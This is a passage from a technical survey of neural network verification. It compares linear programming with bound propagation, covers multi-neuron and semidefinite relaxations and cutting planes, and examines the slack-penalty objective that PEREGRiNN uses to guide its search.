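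A linear programming solver cannot make this improvement within a single program. The triangle's upper inequality contains u/(u − l) multiplied by z, so if l and u were variables, the constraint would no longer be linear. The solver could find the better bound by first minimising z4 in a separate program. Propagation cannot give tighter bounds than a verifier that does this for every neuron, but that verifier must again solve two programs per neuron.

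Xu and colleagues observed the same effect on a real network. The linear program built from untuned bounds was much tighter than untuned propagation, but tuning soon made propagation tighter than that program. When they rebuilt the program with the tuned bounds, it was slightly tighter than tuned propagation.

Verifiers mostly get this benefit only once. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, existing tools compute the hidden neurons' bounds before the search and then keep them fixed, because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. In a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, propagating all the bounds again can take 10 seconds per subproblem. The paper's faster alternative only re-evaluates the linear functions from the first pass on a smaller box of inputs, which takes 0.3 seconds.

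### When each method is worth its cost

Xu and colleagues measured how much the choice between linear programming and propagation affects the time a full search takes. The times below are from 2020 and are averages for the easiest of three sets of properties, on a network with 3,172 ReLUs that classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The first method, BaBSR, solves a linear program for each subproblem on one CPU core, and the others use a GPU that was already several years old.

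| Bounding method | Average time |
|---|---|
| Linear program for each subproblem (BaBSR) | 522.5 s |
| Untuned propagation, many subproblems at once | 587.1 s |
| Tuned propagation, one subproblem at a time | 94.1 s |
| Tuned propagation, many subproblems at once | 11.9 s |

Untuned propagation was slower overall than linear programming, even when it processed hundreds of subproblems in parallel, because its bounds were too loose to settle enough of them. With tuned slopes, the search still needed 2,589 subproblems on average, compared with 585 for BaBSR, but each one took about 5 milliseconds instead of 0.9 seconds.

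The advantage was smaller on the hardest set, where the speedup was 4.5 times and 13.0% of the properties still timed out, compared with 35.2% for BaBSR. The one-hour limit kept BaBSR's average time down. The advantage was not limited to α-CROWN. Another GPU method that avoids linear programming solvers, based on a different dual, averaged 15.7 seconds on the easiest set.

In *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round to tighten bounds during a search, even when limited to 10 iterations. A dual method written for GPUs took 0.0028 seconds and was about as accurate. Li and colleagues explain that solvers like Gurobi usually run on CPUs, so a verifier that handles thousands of subproblems together on a GPU would spend most of its time waiting for them. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Closing the Loop* that the leading verifiers are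 now based on tuned propagation.

Linear programming is still a reasonable choice when the network is small or the search needs few subproblems, since a tighter bound may then save more time than it costs. It also catches something that basic propagation misses. After a search has fixed several phases, no input may be able to produce all of them together. A linear program contains the phase constraints and reports that it is infeasible, whereas propagation only replaces each fixed neuron by its line and may go on reporting a violation that no input can cause. Xu and colleagues therefore call a linear programming solver when propagation gets stuck, and they proved that their search would be incomplete without this check. (A later method, β-CROWN, builds the phase constraints into propagation.)

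PEREGRiNN solves a linear program for each subproblem partly because the solver returns a value of h for every neuron. PEREGRiNN compares these values with the pre-activations to find the neurons with the most slack. Propagation by itself returns only a bound and a corner of the input box.

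## Tightening the relaxation beyond single neurons

The bounding methods described so far relax each ReLU separately, using only the bounds l and u on its pre-activation. None of them can give a tighter bound than the triangle linear program does when it uses the tightest bounds that the same relaxation gives for the hidden neurons. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier. In the running example, the limit is an upper bound of 2.0 on f, which is too high to prove that f stays below 1.3.

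### How much the triangle leaves unproved

Salman and colleagues tested whether the barrier matters in practice. They compared the best triangle bound for each test image with an attack called PGD, which follows gradients to look for violations, and with an exact mixed-integer solver limited to an hour per problem. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first two result columns show the share of test images that each method failed to certify. The last shows the share that are truly not robust, given as a range where the exact solver ran out of time.

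| Training | ε | Fast propagation | Best triangle bound | Truly not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 20.43–48.67% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25–34.37% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the certified figure was still at least 27 percentage points from the true one, even with the best triangle bound. Solving the linear programs exactly had closed at most about a quarter of the gap.

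The barrier nearly disappears in the last row because that network was trained to suit this kind of bound. But the network misclassified 39% of unperturbed test images, so the tight bound is of little use. At ε = 0.1, the same training gave a test error of 4.09% and left a gap of under 3 points.

A second experiment used ten images from each dataset to measure the largest ε that each method could certify. For MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the certified ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation PGD found that changed the network's answer. Some of that gap may come from PGD missing smaller perturbations.

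### Using all of a neuron's inputs

The triangle keeps only one fact about a neuron's inputs, the range of their weighted sum. Its upper line for the first neuron of the example, h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, allows h1 = 1 at every point where x1 + x2 = 0, from the centre of the square to the corner (−1, 1). But ReLU(x1 + x2) can never exceed x1 + 1, because x2 is at most 1 and x1 is at least −1. The same argument works with the inputs exchanged, which gives two inequalities:

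h1 ≤ x1 + 1 and h1 ≤ x2 + 1

The average of these upper bounds is the triangle's upper line, so together they are at least as tight as the triangle everywhere. At (−1, 1), the first bound forces h1 to 0, its true value.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* derives all such inequalities for a neuron whose inputs lie in a box. For each input i with weight wi, let ai be the end of its range that makes wi xi smallest and bi the other end. Choose a set I of inputs and one further input j. The inequality is

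h ≤ Σ wi(xi − ai) + ℓ(I)(xj − aj)/(bj − aj),

where the sum runs over I, and ℓ(I) is the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their a ends and all others are at their b ends. The choice is allowed if ℓ(I) is at least 0 and moving input j to aj as well would make it negative. For the first neuron, taking I = {1} and j = 2 gives ℓ(I) = −1 + 1 = 0, which leaves h1 ≤ x1 + 1.

Together with h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the input bounds, these inequalities describe the convex hull of the neuron's output as a function of its whole input vector. Anderson and colleagues had already obtained the same relaxation from a mixed-integer formulation with one extra variable per neuron.

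A neuron with 100 inputs can need about 5 × 10^30 of these inequalities, too many for a verifier to list. But finding the one that a given point violates most takes time proportional to the number of inputs. The paper uses this search in two verifiers. OptC2V solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and repeats this for three rounds. FastC2V uses backward propagation and replaces a neuron's upper line with the most violated inequality before making a second pass.

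One replacement is enough in the running example. The first pass returns (−1, 1) with h1 = 1, which breaks h1 ≤ x1 + 1. With that inequality as the upper line for h1, the second pass gives

f ≤ 1.1 + 0.05 x1 − 0.05 x2 ≤ 1.2,

so the property holds, and the verifier has not had to condition any neuron. A linear program with both new inequalities for each unstable neuron gets 1.1.

The paper tested the methods on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, using a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.026. An attack found violations for some of the correctly classified images, so a verifier could prove at most 842 robust.

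| Method | Images verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation (DeepPoly) | 160 | 0.7 s |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 s |
| Triangle linear program | 201 | 50.5 s |
| OptC2V | 429 | 136.7 s |

FastC2V beat the triangle linear program on six of the seven networks in the experiment while taking about a sixth of the time. The exception was a convolutional network whose training had made it easy to verify.

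### Inequalities that join two or more neurons

The 1.1 in the running example comes from the point x = (0, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1. Each value is reasonable by itself, because the first neuron's output averages 1 over the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second's averages 1 over the other two. But no single mixture of inputs centred on (0, 0) gives both averages, and a relaxation that treats the neurons separately cannot rule out the combination.

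The two pre-activations depend on the same inputs, so they cannot both be extreme. On the square, |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. Checking the four phase combinations against this limit shows that every real input satisfies

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

When both neurons are active, for example, the inequality reduces to z1 + z2 ≤ 2. At x = (0, 0) the right-hand side is 1, so the inequality removes the false point h1 = h2 = 1, which both triangles allow. It also removes the spurious counterexample at (−1, 1), where the right-hand side is 0 but the triangle program had h1 = 1.

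Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, the inequality says that h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1. Substituting this into the output gives

f = h1 + 0.1 h2 − x1 ≤ 1 − 0.9 h2 ≤ 1.0,

which is the true maximum. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, derive the same two-neuron inequality in a worked example with almost the same input region.

Verifiers have to find such inequalities automatically. kPoly, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes small groups of k neurons from one layer, bounds the sums and differences of their pre-activations, and computes the convex hull of the group's inputs and outputs. The hull has 2k dimensions, and computing it exactly takes several minutes for one group of four ReLUs. PRIMA computes a slightly larger region in under 50 milliseconds. It splits the group's input region according to which ReLUs are active, adds the outputs one at a time, and merges the pieces with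 an approximate algorithm whose result always contains the exact hull.

Using more groups also takes more computation, and a layer of 100 neurons contains 161,700 groups of three. PRIMA therefore uses only a selection of groups with limited overlap. On the five-layer MNIST network above, it verified 510 images, averaging 159 seconds each, while kPoly verified 441, averaging 307 seconds each. PRIMA also tightened the hidden neurons' bounds with linear and mixed-integer programs, so only part of its improvement over the plain triangle program comes from the joint inequalities.

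*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) reduces the computation by joining only two or three neurons per round, all from the same layer. It chooses them with a score adapted from the rules that verifiers use to pick a neuron for conditioning. Two neurons give 4 inequalities and three give 20. The method fixes the coefficients of each inequality in advance, then looks for the tightest valid constant. It bounds the left-hand side under every combination of the chosen neurons' phases and keeps the weakest bound, because it holds in all cases.

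With a limit of 235 minutes per problem, the verifier Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness problems when the method ran as a step before its search, and 202 without it. A version that joined nearly all the unstable neurons solved only 94, mostly because computing the inequalities took too long. None of the test networks used ReLUs alone. Most used leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs, so the size of the gain may differ on pure ReLU networks.

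### Cutting planes inside bound propagation

Mixed-integer solvers tighten relaxations with cutting planes, or cuts, which are extra linear inequalities that remove false points without removing real ones. The exact formulation gives each unstable neuron a variable s that equals 1 in the active phase and 0 in the inactive phase, and replaces the triangle's upper line with

h ≤ us and h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

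If s can take any value from 0 to 1, these constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation. A cut can combine z, h and s for neurons in any layers, whereas kPoly and PRIMA only combine neurons in the same layer.

Earlier propagation methods could not use cuts of this general form. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, solved this with GCP-CROWN, which gives each cut a multiplier β ≥ 0. The two-neuron inequality shows how this works. Since x1 + 1 − h1 − h2 is never negative on a real input, adding β times this quantity to f cannot lower its maximum:

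f ≤ (1 − β) h1 + (0.1 − β) h2 − (1 − β) x1 + β

Backward propagation then proceeds as usual. With a lower slope of 0, the bound is 2 − β for every β from 0 to 1, so it falls from 2.0 without the cut (β = 0) to the true maximum of 1.0 at β = 1. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and GCP-CROWN finds good multipliers by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for slopes.

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from the commercial solver CPLEX, with CPLEX's own search switched off. CPLEX runs on the CPU while the GPU searches, and GCP-CROWN adds each new cut as it arrives, so a slow solver does not hold up the search. Because the cuts hold for the original problem, they also hold for every subproblem. On 30 hard image-robustness problems from the 2021 verification competition, GCP-CROWN proved 23, while the best competition tools had each proved 11. Attacks showed that at most 27 were provable.

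A later method, BICCOS, derives cuts from the search itself. If the search proves that no violation has neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, the cut s1 ≤ s2 excludes that combination from the rest of the search. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, uses both kinds of cut, according to Ladner and colleagues.

### Semidefinite relaxation

In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation instead. The constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h² = hz describe a ReLU exactly, with the equation forcing h to equal 0 or z. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables, such as h1² or x1h1, with a new variable, which makes the quadratic equations linear. It then arranges these variables in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that any matrix of the actual products satisfies. The matrix includes products of different neurons,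 so the relaxation links neurons without anyone having to choose groups.

In effect, the quadratic constraints only have to hold on average over several points. In the running example, the input limits become x1² ≤ 1 and x2² ≤ 1, and the relaxed maximum of f is √2, about 1.41. The solution is an average of two real runs of the network, on the inputs (0, √2) and (−√2, 0). Both inputs lie outside the square, but x1² and x2² each average 1 over the pair. The bound is much tighter than the triangle's 2.0, but still too high to prove f < 1.3.

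Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle program is tighter than the semidefinite relaxation when each layer has only one neuron, but can be looser when neurons interact.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the matrix has an entry for every pair of variables. Zhang and colleagues compare several verifiers on a convolutional MNIST network for which attacks showed that at most 76.5% of images could be certified. SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier designed for larger networks, certified 43.4% and took over 20 hours per image. β-CROWN, which combines propagation with a search, certified 70.5% in 21.1 seconds per image. SDP-CROWN (2025) is meant to keep some of the tightness with much less computation. It uses semidefinite reasoning to derive a linear bound that links the neurons of a layer, and adds only one parameter per layer to ordinary propagation. It is designed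 for input regions that limit the Euclidean size of a perturbation, rather than the change to each pixel.

### What tighter relaxations cannot do

Switching to another network that computes the same function does not always avoid the barrier, even when the function is very simple. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x1, x2) has exact triangle bounds on every input box.

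The obvious network for max(x1, x2) is x2 + h, where h = ReLU(x1 − x2). On the square [−1, 1]², the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which reaches 2 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. By the theorem, adding neurons or layers cannot remove every such error. The theorem does not apply to relaxations over a neuron's whole input vector. Here, such a relaxation gives h ≤ 1 − x2, so the upper bound on x2 + h is 1, the exact maximum.

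The limit appears only with two or more inputs. Baader and colleagues showed that any piecewise-linear function of one input that is convex or monotone can be expressed by a network for which the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds. With multi-neuron relaxations, a single layer is enough to get exact bounds for any piecewise-linear function of one input.

The tightest multi-neuron relaxation that works one layer at a time computes the convex hull of each layer as a whole. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that even this relaxation is incomplete and that its error can be arbitrarily large.

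In their example, the first layer maps the square to a set of outputs (u1, u2) that includes (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 at every point the first layer can reach. The convex hull of the first layer's outputs contains (1, 1), where the result is 0. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude this point, because they only describe what the network does after the first layer, and (1, 1) is a valid input to that part. The relaxed minimum is therefore at most 0, whereas the true minimum is 1.

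The same limit holds for relaxations that treat any fixed number of consecutive layers together. The convex hull of the entire network would give exact bounds, but computing it is as hard as the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues found two ways to make a layer-by-layer relaxation exact. One adds a polynomial number of ReLUs without changing the network's function. This does not work for single-neuron relaxations. The other divides the input region into convex pieces and bounds each one separately, which takes fewer pieces with multi-neuron relaxations than with single-neuron ones. In practice, complete verifiers still rely on conditioning.

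### Fewer subproblems or faster ones

A tighter relaxation settles more subproblems without splitting them, but each subproblem takes longer to bound. Zhang and colleagues measured both effects on 100 robustness properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per property.

| Method | Average time | Average subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation without cuts (β-CROWN) | 118.23 s | 208,018 | 3% |
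| Mixed-integer solver with α-CROWN bounds | 335.50 s | 8,523 | 3% |
| Propagation with cuts (GCP-CROWN) | 4.07 s | 2,581 | 0% |

The mixed-integer solver needed far fewer subproblems than β-CROWN but was slower overall, because it spent about 39 milliseconds on each, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN needed the fewest subproblems and spent about 1.6 milliseconds on each. Its speed advantage on typical problems is smaller than the difference in average times, because each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds. Three timeouts account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average, and it averaged about 10.5 seconds on the other 97 properties. The cuts helped most on the three properties that β-CROWN could not finish.

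Cuts can also slow a verifier down. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, GCP-CROWN certified 48.5% of images in an average of 57.8 seconds, compared with 46.5% in 32.2 seconds for β-CROWN. PRIMA, which does not search, also had mixed results against β-CROWN. Out of 100 images, PRIMA verified 57 and β-CROWN 43 on one CIFAR-10 network, while on another PRIMA verified 43 and β-CROWN 46.

These results favour computing the time-consuming inequalities once, for the original problem, and reusing them while fast propagation handles the subproblems. GCP-CROWN does this with its cuts. Shmuel and Katz also run their joint relaxation only before the search, because repeating it for each subproblem would take too long. The best choice depends on the network, and α,β-CROWN switches to a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks.

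PEREGRiNN relaxes each neuron separately, so the barrier fully applies to it. The whole-input and joint inequalities are linear, so its linear program could include them directly, though each one would make every later solve slightly slower.

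## Choosing the objective and penalising relaxation error

When the relaxed linear program is feasible, infinitely many points usually satisfy its constraints. The objective does not affect feasibility, but it determines which of these points the solver returns and therefore how much that point helps the rest of the search.

### Three objectives for the same constraints

The simplest choice is to have no objective. The solver then stops at the first point that satisfies every constraint. This saves time, but the point is arbitrary because it depends on where the solver started and how it moved.

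The second choice is the worst-case margin, found by maximising the amount by which the output enters the unsafe set. Slides from FMCAD, a conference on formal methods, reduce verifying a network with one output to finding that output's minimum or maximum. This objective gave the relaxed maximum of 2.0 in the running example, and the verifier can compare its value between subproblems. If the unsafe set has several inequalities that must hold together, as in the head-on rule for ACAS Xu, the program maximises an extra variable t, constrained to be no larger than any of the margins. The property holds if the maximum is negative.

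A third option, used by PEREGRiNN, is to keep the unsafe set as a constraint and minimise a penalty on relaxation error, so the solver searches for a violation as close as possible to a real run of the network. This also works when there is no obvious margin to maximise. Khedr and colleagues allow convex constraints that relate the input to the output, such as a limit on how far a controller may move a robot from its current position, and the penalty is the same for all of them.

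The penalty is the sum of the slacks, where a neuron's slack is h − z. In the running example, with f ≥ 1.3 as a constraint, the program is

minimise (h1 − x1 − x2) + (h2 − x1 + x2) = h1 + h2 − 2x1

subject to the triangle inequalities and the limits on x1 and x2. The minimum is 0.9, at x = (0.4, 1) with h1 = 1.7 and h2 = 0. To check that nothing smaller is possible, add three times the unsafe inequality, twice the upper inequality for h1, the limit x2 ≤ 1 and 0.7 times h2 ≥ 0. The result is h1 + h2 − 2x1 ≥ 0.9.

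The table compares the three objectives. The first row shows one point that a solver might return when it has no objective. This point is a corner of the feasible region, and its values are rounded.

| Objective | Input | Relaxed f | Slack on neurons 1 and 2 | Relaxation error on neurons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one possible answer) | (0.56, 1) | 1.3 | 0.22 and 1.22 | 0.22 and 0.78 |
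| Worst-case margin | (−1, 1) | 2.0 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Sum of slacks | (0.4, 1) | 1.3 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0 |

The real network outputs 1.0 at all three inputs, so all three counterexamples are spurious. In the first row, most of the relaxation error is on the second neuron, although its weight in f is only 0.1 and its error adds less than 0.08 to the output. With either of the other objectives, all the error is on the first neuron, the one that prevents the proof.

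### Slack is not the same as relaxation error

The last two columns of the table differ because slack measures the distance from h to z, whereas the correct output of a ReLU is max(0, z). The two quantities are related by

slack = relaxation error + max(0, −z).

A neuron's slack, h − z, equals its error when z is at least 0. When z is negative, a neuron that correctly outputs 0 still has a slack of −z. At (0.4, 1), the second neuron has z = −0.6 and h = 0, so its output is correct but its slack is 0.6. The first neuron has z = 1.4 and h = 1.7, so its output is wrong by 0.3, but its slack is also 0.3, half the second neuron's.

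PEREGRiNN uses slack to choose which neuron to condition next. If it ranked all the neurons by slack here, it would choose the second, which is already correct, so it has to discard the neurons at valid points before ranking the rest. The algorithm in Khedr's thesis does this by choosing only from a list of relaxed neurons, which at (0.4, 1) contains only the first neuron.

The upper inequality of the triangle also affects which point has the least slack. Without it, as in the program printed in the PEREGRiNN paper, the minimum is at (1, 1), where h1 = 2.3 and h2 = 0. The first neuron has a slack of 0.3 and the second has none, because its pre-activation is exactly 0. With the inequality, h1 cannot exceed 2 at (1, 1). Moving left from (1, 1) along the edge x2 = 1, the triangle first allows an error of 0.3 at x1 = 0.4. The second neuron's pre-activation there is −0.6, which accounts for the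 extra slack.

If the program omits the upper inequality, the penalty matters more, because the constraints alone no longer keep h close to the real network's values.

Penalising slack can also steer the solver away from a real violation. Suppose a network has a single ReLU with z between −2 and 2, its output is h − 0.9z, and outputs of 0.5 or more are unsafe. Real violations exist wherever z is below about −0.56. The neuron is inactive there and correctly outputs 0, but its slack, h − z, is at least 0.56. The solver instead returns z = 1.25 with h = 1.625, where the slack is only 0.375. That point is spurious because the network's real output at z = 1.25 is 0.125. A verifier that relied on this point would have to condition the neuron to find a real violation, even though the feasible region already contained one.

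### The sparsity argument

Khedr and colleagues justify the penalty partly by its tendency to make slacks exactly zero. Slacks are never negative, so their sum equals their L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. Minimising an L1 norm often makes many entries exactly zero, whereas minimising the sum of squares usually leaves many small nonzero entries. Statisticians use the same property to fit models with few variables. Khedr and colleagues therefore argue that the penalty encourages the solver to leave as few neurons undetermined as possible.

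The argument works for active neurons, for which zero slack means that h is correct, but it is weaker for inactive ones. A neuron with zero slack satisfies h = z, and since h cannot be negative, the neuron must be active or at the corner. The penalty thus favours points where neurons are active over equally valid points where they are inactive, and a real run of the network can have a large total slack if many neurons are inactive. In the running example, every point that satisfies f ≥ 1.3 has positive slack on both neurons, even though only one of them needs to have an incorrect h.

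Even for active neurons, the penalty tends to produce sparsity but does not guarantee it. Minimising the number of undetermined neurons directly would be a combinatorial problem, so the penalty uses the L1 norm as a convex substitute for that number. Because the penalty is linear, the program remains a linear program.

The method's first version minimised the sum of the outputs h themselves, which Khedr and colleagues then called slack variables. This penalty has the opposite bias, because an active neuron adds its full output to the penalty even when that output is correct, while an inactive neuron that correctly outputs 0 adds nothing. In the running example, the smallest possible sum is 0.3, at inputs with x1 = −1, where the first neuron should be inactive but outputs 0.3.

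### Pushing slack towards the input

PEREGRiNN fixes neurons layer by layer from the input, so slack in a deep layer does not help it choose the next neuron. It therefore gives each layer a weight and minimises

q1 S1 + q2 S2 + … + qn Sn,

where Si is the total slack in layer i. The weights increase with depth, which makes slack in later layers more expensive and encourages the solver to move it to earlier ones. (The first version's text describes the weights as penalising earlier layers strongly, but its formula has them increasing with depth, which is the order that produces the intended effect.)

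The running example needs a second hidden layer to show this. The new layer has one neuron with pre-activation z4 = f − 1, and its output h4 is the network's output. The old property, f < 1.3, becomes h4 < 0.3. The triangle bounds on f allow z4 to range from −1.8 to 1.0, so the new neuron is unstable and needs its own triangle relaxation.

The false violation can now come from either layer. At (1, 1), the first layer can be exact, with f = 1.0 and z4 = 0. The new neuron's triangle still allows h4 = 0.3, which is a slack of 0.3 in the second layer. Alternatively, the first layer can produce f = 1.3 at (0.4, 1), as before, with a slack of 0.9, and the new neuron is then exact. With equal weights, the solver returns the first option because 0.3 is less than 0.9. If the second layer's weight is more than three times the first layer's, it returns the second option, which puts the slack in the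 first layer, where the search is about to condition a neuron.

Khedr and colleagues go further and state that suitable weights guarantee that the earliest unconditioned layer has the most total slack. They give no proof but refer to techniques from satisfiability modulo convex programming (SMC), an earlier framework for problems that combine true-or-false variables with convex constraints. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) applied SMC to a ReLU network that steers a robot, giving each neuron a true-or-false variable that selects its phase.

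An SMC solver proposes values for the true-or-false variables and then checks whether the resulting convex constraints can all hold. If they cannot, it looks for a short explanation to rule out similar proposals. In some problems the constraints have a natural order, such as the successive steps of a robot's path, and a good explanation is the shortest initial run of constraints that already conflicts. To find it, the solver lets each constraint be broken by an amount s_i, minimises the total and adds the rule

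s_i ≥ (s̄/δ)(s_1 + … + s_(i−1)),

where δ is a small numerical tolerance and s̄ is the most total slack that any point in the domain could need.

The rule heavily penalises breaking a constraint early in the order. If δ = 0.01 and s̄ = 10, a slack of 0.02 on the first constraint forces a slack of at least 20 on the second and 20,020 on the third. A solution that breaks an early constraint therefore always has a higher objective value than one that satisfies it and breaks a later one. The SMC theorem proves that the minimum satisfies the longest possible initial run of constraints, up to the tolerance.

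This differs from PEREGRiNN's problem in two ways. The SMC rule pushes slack to the end of the order, so PEREGRiNN would have to list its layers from last to first. More importantly, the SMC solver can increase a slack whenever the rule requires it, because s_i only has to be large enough. In PEREGRiNN the slack is fixed at h − z, and the triangle caps it at −l. Adding the SMC rule as a constraint could exclude real runs of the network, and the program might become infeasible even though a violation exists. Weights in the objective avoid this problem, but the SMC theorem does not cover them.

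A small network shows that the guarantee as stated is too strong. Take one input x between −1 and 1, a first layer with a = ReLU(x), and a second layer with b = ReLU(10a − 5) and c = ReLU(a). The output is b + c, and it is unsafe at 0.1 or below. Any unsafe point must have a ≤ 0.1, so the pre-activation of b is at most −4 and its slack is at least 4. The slack in the first layer cannot exceed 1. The second layer therefore has more slack whatever the weights are, even though b may be correctly inactive.

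A linear program over a bounded region has an optimum at one of finitely many corners. So if each layer's weight is large enough compared with the weights of the layers before it, the solver in effect minimises the slack in the last layer first, then in the layer before it, and so on back to the first. This moves slack towards the input in the two-layer version of the running example, but it does not ensure that the first layer ends up with the most slack.

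Weights large enough for such a guarantee depend on bounds on the slacks and are often huge, which can make the solver numerically unstable. PEREGRiNN uses a simpler rule instead:

q_i = 10⁻⁷ × 1000^i

The weights are 0.0001 for the first layer and 0.1 for the second. Khedr and colleagues found experimentally that these values concentrated the slack in the earliest layers, as intended. Khedr's thesis describes the same penalty but gives no values for the weights. The rule does not entirely avoid the numerical problem. In the largest network Khedr and colleagues tested, which has six hidden layers, the last penalty weight is 10¹¹, or 10¹⁵ times the first, while double-precision arithmetic carries only about 16 significant digits.

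### Penalising the true relaxation error

Penalising the relaxation error itself would avoid the bias towards active neurons. The error is h − max(0, z), which equals min(h, h − z), the distance from h to the closer of its two permitted values. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022), which is connected with the verifier Marabou, proposed minimising the total of these errors. It calls the total the sum of infeasibilities, after a method in convex optimisation.

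This total reaches zero only when every neuron's output is correct. If the program requires the output to be unsafe, a total of zero means the solver has found a real violation, and a minimum above zero proves that none exists. Neither conclusion holds in general for the sum of slacks. Its minimum may be positive because of neurons that are correctly inactive, as in the single-neuron example, where the slack was positive at every real violation.

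The error is hard to minimise because it is not a convex function. With bounds of −2 and 2, the points (z, h) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both lie on the ReLU and have an error of 0, but their midpoint, (0, 1), has an error of 1. A convex function's value at the midpoint could not exceed the average of its values at the two ends. A linear programming solver therefore cannot minimise the error directly. Reformulating the problem is also unlikely to make it easy in general, because deciding whether the minimum is zero is the original verification problem, which is NP-complete.

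The error does become linear once we choose a phase for the neuron and measure its distance from that phase only. The cost is h − z for the active phase and h for the inactive phase. For any choice of phases across the network, one linear program finds the point with the lowest total cost. The true minimum is the smallest result over all the choices. In the running example there are four:

| Phase assumed for neurons 1 and 2 | Cost | Minimum with f ≥ 1.3 | Example of an input that reaches it |
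|---|---|---|---|
| active, active | (h1 − z1) + (h2 − z2) | 0.9 | (0.4, 1) |
| active, inactive | (h1 − z1) + h2 | 0.3 | (0.4, 1) |
| inactive, active | h1 + (h2 − z2) | 0.9 | (−1, −0.4) |
| inactive, inactive | h1 + h2 | 0.3 | (−1, 1) |

The smallest value, 0.3, is above zero, so these four programs together prove the property. The first row is PEREGRiNN's sum of slacks, and the last is the first version of the penalty. Each assumes one phase for every neuron and never changes it. Changing the assumed phases can reveal a real violation that a fixed choice misses. In the single-neuron example, the active phase gave a minimum of 0.375 at a spurious point, but the inactive phase gives 0 at a real violation.

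Choosing phases in the cost leaves the constraints unchanged, whereas conditioning removes part of the feasible region. A poor choice in the cost therefore only gives the solver a less useful direction.

With N unstable neurons there are 2^N possible costs, too many to try them all. Wu and colleagues therefore introduced DeepSoI, a stochastic local search for reducing the total relaxation error. It starts from one choice of phases and tries to improve it through a series of small, partly random changes, using a linear program to compute the cost of each choice.

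A search of this kind can stop as soon as the total reaches zero, because the violation is then real. If it stops at a positive total, another choice might still reach zero, so it cannot prove safety by itself. Wu and colleagues put DeepSoI inside a complete search, where it replaces the convex solver's usual check at each step. They designed it to guide the search towards a counterexample, provide better information for choosing the next neuron and create more opportunities for deriving bounds. However, each step may require several linear programs, whereas PEREGRiNN solves one.

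### PEREGRiNN's test bed

Khedr and colleagues tested their penalty on image robustness, using three MNIST networks from the 2020 verification competition. Each network has 784 inputs, 10 outputs and hidden layers of 256 neurons.

| Network | Hidden layers | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| FC1 | 2 | 512 |
| FC2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| FC3 | 6 | 1,536 |

The experiments used 50 test images, including the 25 from the competition, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.02 or 0.05. With three networks, this gives 300 test cases. The property being checked holds in some cases and not in others, so the verifiers had to find counterexamples as well as proofs.

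PEREGRiNN is written in Python and solves its linear programs with Gurobi 9.1. Before searching, it samples points uniformly from the input polytope and runs them through the network, which can find an easy violation without solving a linear program. Each test ran on a virtual machine with one processor core and 30 GB of memory. SLEBoK, an online catalogue, lists the code under the permissive MIT licence, with a dependency on Gurobi, which is commercial.

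### Comparing the objectives in practice

To measure how much the penalty contributes, Khedr ran four versions of PEREGRiNN that differed only in the objective. The first used the weighted sum of slacks, and the second gave every layer the same weight. The third had a constant objective, so it only checked feasibility. The fourth used the layer weights in reverse order, which pushes slack away from the input. Removing features made the verifier much slower, so Khedr left out FC2 and FC3 at ε = 0.05 and used the remaining 200 cases.

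The weighted penalty performed best when the time limit was longer than about 1.2 seconds. Equal weights came second and did considerably better than checking feasibility alone. With shorter limits the weighted penalty was not ahead, which suggests that it makes little difference for cases that PEREGRiNN can settle almost immediately.

The number of calls to the linear programming solver followed the same order. These calls take more computation than any other part of PEREGRiNN. With the weighted penalty, it settled nearly 130 of the 200 cases in fewer than 25 calls each, more than with any other objective. Moving from feasibility to equal weights, and then to increasing weights, also reduced the number of cases in the slow group, which needed between 225 and 325 calls. (The conference version of the paper places this group between 425 and 525 calls but describes the same trend.)

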